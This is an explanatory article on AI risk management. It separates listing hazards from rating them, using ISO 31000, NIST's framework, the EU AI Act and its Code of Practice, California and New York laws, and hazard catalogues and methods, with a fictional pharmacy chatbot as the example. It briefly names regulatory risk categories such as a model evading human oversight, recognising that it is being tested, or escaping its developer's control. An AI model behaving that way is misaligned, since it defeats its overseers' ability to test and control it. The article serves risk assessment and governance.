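# Scoping and Scoring in AI Risk Management: How Hazards Are Identified and How They Are Graded

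## Listing a risk and rating a risk

AI risk management means finding out how an AI system might cause harm, judging how serious each possible harm is, and deciding what to do about it. Companies that build or use AI systems do this work, as do regulators and outside assessors. They take most of their methods from older fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, where people have long had to make decisions about accidents before they happen.

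Scoping and scoring are separate steps in risk management, but they are easy to confuse. Scoping, which standards bodies call risk identification, means finding and describing the hazards, events and consequences to consider. A hazard is a possible source of harm, and listing one doesn't require judging how likely or severe the harm is. Scoring, or risk estimation, means judging the likelihood and severity of each listed risk in words, ranks or numbers. Missing a hazard is therefore a scoping failure, while misjudging one that has been listed is a scoring failure.

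### The ISO 31000 sequence

A common reference for the whole process is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) meant for any organisation and any type of risk. Its core is a sequence of stages: setting the scope and criteria, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

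The standard has no AI example, so here is a fictional one. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chatbot runs on a language model from an outside supplier.

The chain starts with scope and criteria. In ISO's vocabulary, "scope" is narrower than scoping and means the boundaries of the exercise, such as the period, location, inclusions, exclusions and tools. The chain might decide to look at the first year of use in one country. Criteria are the standards it will later use to judge the results. For example, it could decide to accept no more than a 1% chance per year that the chatbot's advice puts a child in hospital. ISO wants organisations to set criteria at the beginning but keep them open to revision. The order matters because a company that picks its limit after seeing the results can choose one that the results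 already meet.

Identification produces a list of risks. The chatbot might give a parent the adult dose for a child. It might recommend a product to a customer who is allergic to it, or a fault might expose customers' health records. The supplier might change the model without notice. The chain cannot prevent that, but ISO asks organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the source. At this stage, the list describes the risks but does not rate them.

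Analysts score risks during the analysis step. Staff could ask the chatbot several thousand questions about children's medicines, count the wrong doses, and estimate how many of those errors would reach a child and how ill the child would become. ISO also expects analysts to consider how well existing controls work and how confident they are in their estimates. Suppose they estimate a 5% chance of such harm per year.

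In the evaluation step, the chain compares that 5% with the 1% limit, and the chatbot fails. The chain can now look for a treatment, analyse the risk further or reconsider what it wanted from the product. If it chooses treatment, it might lower the likelihood by having the chatbot pass every question about a child's dose to a pharmacist. It might also buy insurance, which shares the loss but doesn't change the likelihood, or drop the project. ISO warns that a treatment can bring new risks. For example, a parent who has to wait for a pharmacist at two in the morning may guess the dose. The chain would then add that risk to its list, which is one reason ISO describes the process as iterative, although people usually present it as sequential.

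ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management*. It closed the comment period on a committee draft in March 2026, and the 2018 edition remains current until the new one replaces it.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the chance that the chatbot attracts many new customers to the chain is also a risk. The objectives are the organisation's own. The possibility of a child getting sick counts as a risk because the illness would frustrate one of the chain's objectives, whether legal, moral or commercial.

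ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk differently, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. This definition leaves out new customers and counts harm to the child directly. Guide 51 also breaks the probability into parts. For the wrong dose, these would be how many parents ask about children's medicines (exposure), how often the chatbot answers wrongly (the hazardous event), and how often a parent notices the mistake by reading the packet (the possibility of avoiding the harm).

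The Guide 51 definition seems to fit AI better. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) favours it because the risks of advanced AI extend beyond the developer to society, and adds that many experts reject ISO 31000's inclusion of positive outcomes in risk. ISO 31000 does advise organisations to consider their obligations and stakeholders' views when they set criteria, but a developer that read it narrowly could give a low rating to a harm that falls on strangers and costs the company little. Ziosi and colleagues compromise by taking their structure from ISO 31000 and giving Guide 51 priority on content.

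ISO 31000 and Guide 51 also define "risk analysis" differently. In ISO 31000 it begins after identification has finished, while in Guide 51 it includes identifying the hazards as well as estimating the risk. A company that reports having done a "risk analysis" may therefore have searched for hazards, or may only have rated those it had already identified. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups identifying, estimating and prioritising risks under "risk assessment".

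### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

The clearest way to separate scoping from scoring comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), which predates all of these standards. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* argues that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Scoping covers the first question and leaves the other two to scoring. Kaplan and Garrick worked in nuclear safety, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still defines risk by these questions in *Probabilistic risk analysis*.

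In their notation the risk R is a set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. Scoping identifies sᵢ, and scoring estimates pᵢ and xᵢ. The two steps overlap slightly at xᵢ, because a team that writes down "a child takes an adult dose" has already named a kind of consequence. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick likewise define a hazard as a scenario and its damage, without the probability. For xᵢ, scoring then only has to estimate the size of the damage, meaning how ill the children become, how many are affected and what it costs.

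The table applies this to the pharmacy's chatbot. The figures are fictional and are based on the assumption that at most one of the scenarios happens in a year.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Probability × loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a product to a customer with an allergy | 0.5 | €20,000 | €10,000 | 0.551 |
| Gives a parent the adult dose for a child | 0.05 | €400,000 | €20,000 | 0.051 |
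| A fault exposes customers' health records | 0.001 | €10,000,000 | €10,000 | 0.001 |

The fourth column adds up to €40,000 a year. This is the expected loss, calculated by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by its size and adding the results. Many engineers define risk as expected loss, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives its unit as euros per year when the damage is measured in money. The idea goes back to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre published in 1711, according to *Definitions and Terminology*.

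Kaplan and Garrick thought the definition misleading. The first and third rows of the table have the same expected loss, but the chain could pay for the first out of petty cash, while the third might bankrupt it. They wanted analysts to plot the last column against the size of the loss and report the whole curve, and then a family of such curves to show their uncertainty about the frequencies. They conceded that all this can be reduced to one number, but said that doing so loses a great deal of information. A single number does make comparison easy. For example, a safeguard that would halve the chance of the dosing error saves an expected €10,000 a year, which the chain can compare with the safeguard's price.

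They also objected to using fixed limits in evaluation. A limit like the chain's 1% treats a risk as acceptable or unacceptable in isolation, but they held that no rational person accepts any risk except in return for some benefit. Even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely at little cost. ISO 31000 partly allows for this by having organisations weigh costs and benefits when they choose a treatment, but only for risks they have already selected by comparison with the criteria.

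A chatbot that has never been switched on has no past failures to count, so a figure like 0.001 cannot be a failure rate taken from its record. Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, and they gave it a fixed meaning using a lottery basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Assigning the data leak a probability of 0.001 means expecting it exactly as much as drawing one particular coupon blindfolded.

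### Scales, and ratings in words, points and numbers

Unlike the table, most ratings of AI risk use labels such as "low" and "high", or points from 1 to 5. Arithmetic that makes sense for euros may not make sense for points. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) gives the standard explanation. It sorts scales by the ways their numbers can be changed without losing what they express.

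An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness scale for minerals, gives an order but no distances. Any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid, so severity levels of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 2 and 10. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, and it can only be changed by multiplying by a constant, as in converting inches to feet. Money and counts of injuries are on ratio scales, so €400,000 is 20 times €20,000. Temperature in Celsius is on what Stevens called an interval scale, which falls between the two. Its degrees are equal but its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

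Average severity ratings can change even when the incidents don't, because they depend on the numbers used to label each level. Suppose one chatbot has caused two incidents of severity 2, and another has caused one of severity 1 and one of severity 3. Both average 2, but if the top level is relabelled from 3 to 10, the averages become 2 and 5.5. Stevens did not want to ban such calculations, which he found often led to useful results, but he held that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The steps in risk ratings can be very unequal. If the three losses in the table were rated 1, 2 and 3, the loss rated 3 would be 500 times the loss rated 1. Some statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, dislike his whole scheme as a guide to analysis, but the relabelling problem does not depend on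 accepting all of it.

NIST distinguishes three forms of rating by whether they use numbers and whether those numbers keep their meaning outside the assessment. Qualitative rating uses categories without numbers. Its results can be simple adjectives (Paté-Cornell, 2025), as when an analyst calls the dosing error "unlikely but serious". Semi-quantitative rating uses bins, scales or representative numbers whose meaning holds only within the assessment, such as 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 4 out of 5 for severity. Touzet and colleagues give the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood on a risk matrix, a grid that assigns each pair a risk level. Quantitative rating uses numbers that keep their meaning and proportions outside the assessment, such as a 5% chance per year of losing €400,000.

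The semi-quantitative form needs the most care because its points look like quantities but usually behave like ranks. Multiplying 2 by 4 gives the dosing error a score of 8, but the scale does not support the conclusion that it is half as bad as something scoring 16. ISO 31000 permits all three forms, depending on the purpose and the available information and resources. Touzet and colleagues argue for numbers but accept that they are not always feasible, partly because the science of measuring AI systems is still immature.

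### What a missing step costs

Leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect on the expected loss as giving it a probability of zero. Nobody compares the scenario with the risk criteria or treats it. In one respect, an omission is worse than a rating that is too low, because a colleague can see a low rating and dispute it. ISO/IEC Guide 51 similarly defines "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm.

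Critics raised this problem against the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear accidents. They argued that no analysis deserves trust, because the possible scenarios are infinite and any list of them is finite. One of Kaplan and Garrick's two replies was that the alternatives to a reactor have incomplete lists too, so incompleteness alone is not enough reason to reject reactors. This is true, but the gaps in the lists may not be equally large. For example, the pharmacy's alternative to a chatbot is a pharmacist on the telephone, and people have had a long time to learn how that goes wrong.

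The other reply was to add a line to the list for "other" scenarios and give it a probability. Analysts always have some evidence for that probability, because they know that nothing in this category has happened yet. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much weight to give it. If unforeseen accidents happen independently at an average rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). At a rate of one accident a year, the chance of seeing none in three years is about 5%, so three quiet years are strong evidence against frequent surprises. At a rate of one a century, the chance is about 97%, so the analyst learns almost nothing from those three years. This is a problem for AI, where the record is short and the worst scenarios are supposed to be rare. The extra line at least makes analysts state an allowance for surprises, but it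 doesn't show which safeguards to build against them.

The opposite failure is a long list without ratings. If the pharmacy's staff list 200 hazards and rate none of them, they have no reason to work on the children's doses before the opening hours. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios cannot support real trade-offs without estimates, and that estimates alone give an incomplete picture of the risk. They find that most existing work on AI treats the two separately, and that people choose what to quantify based more on what they can measure than on which paths to harm matter most.

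Many techniques do both jobs. An event tree starts from something going wrong and branches forward through what might follow, while a fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome and works back through its possible causes. In both, the analyst scopes by drawing the branches and scores by assigning probabilities to them. Ziosi and colleagues likewise treat the subdivisions within their stages as conceptual and expect techniques to overlap. This overlap can help analysts find risks. For example, an analyst estimating how often a parent would catch a wrong dose has to picture the parent reading the packet, and may then realise that some parents will ask the chatbot about tablets that are no longer in their packet.

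## What AI laws and standards ask for at each step

Most AI laws and standards require companies to list risks, rate them and decide which to accept. They divide this work differently, and hardly any set a maximum level of risk. Companies usually choose that level themselves, and they can often choose whether to rate risks in words, points or probabilities.

### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

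NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and then into 72 subcategories. Govern covers policies and responsibilities. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), scoring starts before Measure, although the function names suggest that organisations scope in Map and score in Measure.

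Map begins with scoping. Organisations describe the system's purpose, users and setting, and look for risks in each component, including third-party software and data. The pharmacy chain would therefore have to examine its supplier's language model as well as its own website. The framework has no fixed list of hazards, although NIST later published one for generative AI. In subcategory Map 5.1, the organisation then records the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. It can draw on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from outsiders. By the end of Map it should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision", so the chain could rate the chatbot's risks and drop the project before reaching Measure.

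In Measure, organisations choose metrics and test the system. Under Measure 1.1, they start with the most significant risks, which they can identify only from what they learned in Map. If the chain's staff guess in Map that the chatbot will rarely give a wrong dose, they may never ask it the several thousand questions that would prove them wrong. NIST partly guards against this by having organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure, so a reviewer can at least see what was left out. Organisations also repeat the functions and can use test results to correct their ratings, but only for risks they tested.

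The organisation bases its final decision on a risk tolerance it sets for itself in Map 1.5. Measure 2.6 calls for evidence that the risk remaining after safeguards is within this tolerance. Manage then covers whether to proceed and which risks to treat first. The pharmacy chain, with its limit of 1%, would have to fix its chatbot. A competitor with a limit of 10% could release the same chatbot, and both companies would be following the framework. NIST could hardly have chosen one limit for both hospitals and video games, and regulators can impose their own. But customers can learn little about how safe a company's systems are from its statement that it follows the framework.

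On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories, so organisations that use the first version will not have to change much. The draft has more on generative AI and agents, and puts more emphasis on AI's benefits. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027.

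In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to a notice above the framework. Such deletions affect scoping but not the method of scoring. An organisation can still list misinformation as a hazard, but the framework would no longer prompt it to do so.

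### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) defines risk by probability and severity, as Guide 51 does, but it sorts AI systems by categories that legislators set in advance, not by estimates of either one. Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness, and the Act's main duties apply to systems with those uses. A system also counts as high-risk if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of a product such as a lift, and EU product law requires an outside body to check that product.

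In effect, the legislators scored whole categories of use once, so that companies don't have to score each system to learn which rules apply. This makes the rules easier to predict, and a company gains little by understating its risk estimates. But systems within a category can differ greatly, and a dangerous system can have a use that is not on the list. Annex III, for example, does not mention answering customers' questions about medicines. The pharmacy's chatbot would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside check, which depends largely on what its maker says it is for and not on the estimated 5% chance of harm.

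The provider's stated purpose also matters for safety components. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). According to its preamble, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not qualify.

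The EU AI Act exempts a system with a listed use from the high-risk category if that individual system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act gives no figure for "significant", and the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, makes the judgement itself. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

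The current wording of Article 9, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must then estimate and evaluate these risks, add any that come to light after the system is on the market, and take measures against them. Violations of fundamental rights have no familiar measure like the days in hospital used for injuries, and researchers have proposed special risk matrices for them.

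Providers must estimate risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, but the clause on identification refers only to intended use. They can't estimate a risk without identifying it first, so in practice they have to look for risks from misuse too. If the pharmacy's chatbot were high-risk, its provider would have to consider customers who ask which medicines they can combine to get high.

Article 9 also covers less than ISO 31000, which includes risks whose source the organisation does not control. Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. This makes sense as a limit on legal duties, but it means that a risk is in scope only if the provider can reduce it. The provider has to identify a risk before it can judge that, so its first list has to be longer than the list of risks the law requires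 it to act on.

At the decision step, Article 9 requires that the risk remaining from each hazard and from the system as a whole be "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges the risk, what level is acceptable or how to combine separate hazards into an overall risk. Providers must test systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. The chatbot's threshold might be one wrong children's dose in 10,000 answers. That would limit the chatbot's errors, which are only one part of the probability of harm. Providers must also consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18.

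These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments that changed the dates are in force.

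### The draft European standard and the ISO standards

Late standards were one reason for the delay. European standards bodies write "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request, and once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have been drafting a risk management standard, prEN 18228, to support Article 9. Without it, providers have only the law's general wording and no officially recognised method for rating a risk. The Commission also has the task, set out in the Official Journal, of requesting standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and product law.

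Companies can use two international standards from 2023, but neither fills this gap. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance that applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. It helps most with scoping, because it describes sources of risk that are typical of AI, such as poor training data, lack of transparency and a high degree of automation. It does not prescribe a form of rating. It also uses ISO 31000's definition of risk, which fits the AI Act less well than Guide 51's does.

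ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The organisation must identify its AI risks, assess their consequences and likelihood, and compare the results with its own criteria. It must also assess how its systems affect individuals and societies. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The certificate shows that the organisation has a process for managing risk, but two certified organisations can accept very different levels of risk.

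### The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. In the pharmacy example, these duties could apply to the supplier of the language model, but not to the pharmacy. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code's part on safety, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

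The Code follows the ISO sequence closely. A company goes through the sequence before releasing a model, and if the risks are unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again.

Measure 2.1 requires companies to identify risks through both an open search and a fixed list. In the open search, they compile possible risks of the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They have to consider incidents with similar models and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk to consider, such as a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, evade human oversight or recognise that someone is testing it. The preamble adds that companies should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption, so the search should include dangers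 that have not appeared yet.

The company then decides which of these risks are systemic, using the characteristics in Appendix 1.2. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The company also considers other features, such as speed and irreversibility. Scoping therefore includes some scoring, because a company cannot tell whether an impact is significant without some idea of its severity. If it underestimates a risk at this point, it drops the risk from the list before formally estimating it.

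The fixed list prevents this for the four risks that Appendix 1.4 makes compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Measure 2.2 requires the company to write scenarios for each risk but lets it choose their number and level of detail. Measure 3.3 requires a risk model, which is an account of the steps that lead from the AI model to the harm. For a cyberattack on a hospital, the steps might be that a criminal gets past the AI model's safeguards, the AI model finds a weakness in the hospital's software, the hospital fails to notice the intrusion, and patients miss treatment. A company could then estimate how likely each step is, given the ones before it.

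Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but allows almost any format. The Code's examples include a single label such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The AI Office could roughly calculate the expected loss from the percentage and euro ranges. It could not tell from "moderate" whether the company expects frequent small harms or a rare catastrophe, and another company might use the same label to mean something else.

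### Estimating risk but accepting capability

The Code's rules for estimating a risk and for accepting one use different quantities. Under Measure 4.1, a company sorts its models into risk tiers, which it must define by what a model can do. It may choose to include risk estimates in the definitions too. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The four compulsory risks always need tiers, but companies can use other criteria for any other risk that tiers do not suit.

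Suppose two companies have models that are equally good at finding weaknesses in software. The first company offers its model only to customers whose identity it has checked, and monitors how they use it. The second lets anyone download its model. The first company estimates a 0.1% chance per year of a major attack carried out with its model's help, and the second estimates 2%. If the tiers depend only on capability, both models are in the same tier, although the second estimate is 20 times the first.

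Capability is still a useful measure because a company can test what a model can do before releasing it, whereas the probability of an attack also depends on criminals' plans and other people's defences. Capability is also often necessary for the harm, so if a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, the company can accept that risk without calculating a probability.

This reasoning works less well once a model has the dangerous ability. The risk then depends mainly on who can use the model and how well the safeguards hold, and a tier based on capability measures neither. The Code partly makes up for this. Companies must describe the safeguards they would need at each tier, and the European Commission text also requires a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people get around. Companies must also take the results of their risk analysis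 into account, explain why their use of tiers keeps risk acceptable, and report their reasons to the AI Office. That explanation needs some estimate of the risk at each tier, but the Code has no rule for turning an estimate such as 2% into a decision. Like NIST, the Code lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but under the Code the company must defend its choice to a regulator.

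Measure 4.2 makes the decision binding on companies that follow the Code. They may proceed only if they have found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model.

### Severity cut-offs in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a numerical threshold for severity, which the instruments above do not. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without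 meaningful human oversight.

These numbers are used for scoping. They determine which risks belong on the list but do not rate them. The law has no number for likelihood, only the words "foreseeable and material", which can produce strange results. A 90% chance of an incident that kills 40 people, injures nobody else and causes little property damage falls outside the definition, although the expected number of deaths is 36. A 0.1% chance of an incident that kills 60 people might fall inside it, with an expected 0.06 deaths. Developers have to decide for themselves whether 0.1% is "material".

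It is also unclear what counts as a "single incident". A model might run an extortion campaign against 1,000 companies over several months and cause $1.5 million of damage at each. The $1.5 billion total exceeds the threshold if the campaign is one incident, but each attack counted separately falls far below it. The law gives no test for when a model has contributed "materially" to harm that a person could have caused without it.

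SB 53 does not set an acceptable level of risk either. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they reduce the risks. Developers choose their own thresholds, so a developer that chooses lenient ones has less to comply with.

New York's RAISE Act began with a stricter decision rule. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It did not define how likely the harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban, which was the only rule that could have forbidden a release on grounds of risk. They also replaced most of the text with wording modelled on California's, including its lower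 threshold of more than 50 victims for a catastrophic risk. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### The instruments by step

The table lists what each instrument requires. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and the two state laws share most of their wording, so the table groups them with the instruments they most resemble.

| Instrument | Listing | Rating | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary) | Context, components and impacts, under Map | Likelihood and magnitude under Map 5.1; tests under Measure, most significant risks first | Organisation's own tolerance |
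| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that the provider can reasonably reduce | Estimation and evaluation, with no set format | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable", with no set level |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Open search, plus four compulsory risks | Probability and severity, in almost any format | Company's own tiers, based on capability, with a safety margin |
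| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 (voluntary) | Risks to the organisation's objectives, with AI-specific sources | Consequences and likelihood, in a form the organisation chooses | Organisation's own criteria |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Listed causes, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material", with no set probability | Developer's own published thresholds |

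## How AI hazards are found and listed

A company that has to list its risks can start from a catalogue compiled by others and pick out the entries that apply to its system. It can also examine each part of the system and work out how that part might lead to harm. A catalogue contains hazards that the company's staff might never think of, but it cannot cover every hazard that comes from how they built their system, so most companies have reason to do both.

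### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of categories copied from published classifications of AI risk. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and several other institutions compiled it, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes their method.

On 4 April 2024, the researchers searched Scopus, an academic database, and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI with words such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and "risk" or "hazard". Together with suggestions from experts, this gave them 17,288 documents. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from each decision and moved the most promising documents to the front of the queue. They stopped once they had met several conditions, including 50 irrelevant documents in a row, which left 9,343 documents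 unscreened. They nearly missed an important paper this way. Of four key papers they knew the screening ought to find, the software had placed one several thousand documents further back. When they switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two documents.

A careful database search found 21 of the initial 43 documents, fewer than half. Another 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts. By March 2025, people had recommended 44 more documents, and 22 of those qualified, although some did not exist at the time of the search.

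The researchers then copied out every category and subcategory of risk in the original wording, which gave them 1,612 entries from 65 documents. One person extracted each entry and one person classified it, so some entries are probably in the wrong place. The researchers left out classifications made for a single sector or country, so the pharmacy chain would not find a list made specifically for healthcare there.

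Some of the published classifications sorted risks by cause, such as a mistake by a developer, and others by type of hazard, such as a breach of privacy. The researchers could not merge these into one scheme, so they made two. For each, they took a well-known taxonomy, tried to sort the entries with it, and changed it wherever entries did not fit. Their Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the risk occurs before or after deployment, and whether the outcome is intentional. Their Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains.

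The subdomains overlap. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives a parent the adult dose, the error could belong under "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness", or, if the real problem is that the parent trusted a chatbot, "overreliance and unsafe use". The researchers put each entry only in the subdomain they thought most relevant, so a company that searches a single subdomain will miss related entries. The overlap also matters for later ratings. When experts estimated the probability of catastrophe from each of the 24 subdomains, the researchers warned against combining the estimates into one figure, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

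The MIT AI Risk Repository now has over 1,700 entries. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth version in December, and the numbers in the version history add up to 74 source documents. The entries cover far fewer than 1,700 different hazards, because many documents list the same ones under different names.

The number of entries on a subject also depends on how finely authors divide it. In the 2025 edition of their paper, Slattery and colleagues found exposure to toxic content in 33% of the documents and 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents but made up 5% of the entries. Toxic content's larger share of the entries does not show that it is the greater danger. The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is, so it helps with scoping, but users have to do all the scoring themselves.

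### Other catalogues and incident databases

Other catalogues vary greatly in length. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists only 12 risks. One is "confabulation", meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence, which would cover the wrong dose. Another concerns components from outside suppliers, which would remind the pharmacy chain that its supplier can change the model. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded* (Zeng et al., 2024) has 314 categories, drawn from the policies of AI companies and governments. Company policies are mostly rules about what users may do and what a model may produce, so a taxonomy based on them is likely to be more detailed about misuse than about accidents.

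Users can go through a short list in an afternoon, but its headings are so broad that they still have to think of the specific hazards themselves. A long list names more of those hazards, but people may not finish reading it. Catalogues that cover a single type of hazard can go into more detail. For example, MITRE ATLAS lists the tactics that attackers use against AI systems.

Risk managers also distinguish between typologies, which are classifications based on concepts, and taxonomies, which are based on data. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend typologies for catastrophic risks from AI, because there is no data on AI catastrophes, and taxonomies for the sources of those risks, where some data exists.

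Much of the data comes from incident databases, which collect reports of harm and near misses. MIT's tracker listed over 1,400 incidents by June 2026, sorted by the same domains as the repository. Some researchers build taxonomies directly from such reports. The repository's fourth version includes one based on 499 incidents with generative AI and another based on 135 incidents with chatbots. An incident, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, shows that a hazard is real and often how it came about.

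Incident databases are much less useful for estimating how often incidents happen. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of them depend on voluntary reports, and that people may report the incidents that attract the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Suppose chatbots make 100 offensive remarks and give 1,000 wrong doses in a year. If people report half of the remarks but only 1% of the wrong doses, the database will contain 50 remarks and 10 wrong doses. Offensive remarks will then look five times as common as wrong doses, although they are actually a tenth as common. A parent who notices the mistake by checking the packet has little reason to report it, and one who doesn't notice may never connect the child's illness with the chatbot.

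The databases also don't record how many people used each system without trouble, so even complete reports would not give an incident rate. They cover only events that have already happened. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, tells users to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks.

### Guidewords, failure modes and fishbones

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is one of several methods engineers use to find hazards in a particular system. It comes from the chemical industry. A team writes down what each part of the system should do, then combines quantities such as pressure or flow with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to describe possible deviations. For every combination that makes sense, the team notes what might cause the deviation, what might follow from it, and which safeguards exist.

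For the pharmacy's chatbot, the intention might be "tell the parent the right dose for this child". Applying "more" to the dose gives the adult dose, which most people would have thought of anyway. "Less" gives a dose too small to work, so an infection gets worse. With "no", the chatbot refuses to answer and the parent guesses. If the team then applies "less" to the time between doses, it finds that the chatbot could tell the parent to repeat the medicine after two hours instead of six. The guidewords are most useful for finding less obvious cases like this. A faster related method, the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT), uses broader prompts such as "timing" and "amount" to start a discussion of "what if" questions.

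HAZOP looks for deviations from normal behaviour, so somebody must first describe what the system is for and how it should behave. This is easy for a system that gives advice on doses but very hard for a general-purpose model, which people use for tasks as different as writing poetry and running payroll.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team lists the system's parts and asks how each could fail, why, with what effect, and what would prevent or catch the failure. The chatbot might have a form for the child's age, a database of medicine leaflets, a language model that writes the answer, and a link to a pharmacist. The team might record that the leaflet database is out of date because nobody is responsible for updating it, that the chatbot therefore quotes an old dose, and that the only control is a yearly check. Many versions of FMEA then add a scoring step, in which the team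 multiplies three ratings to get a priority number.

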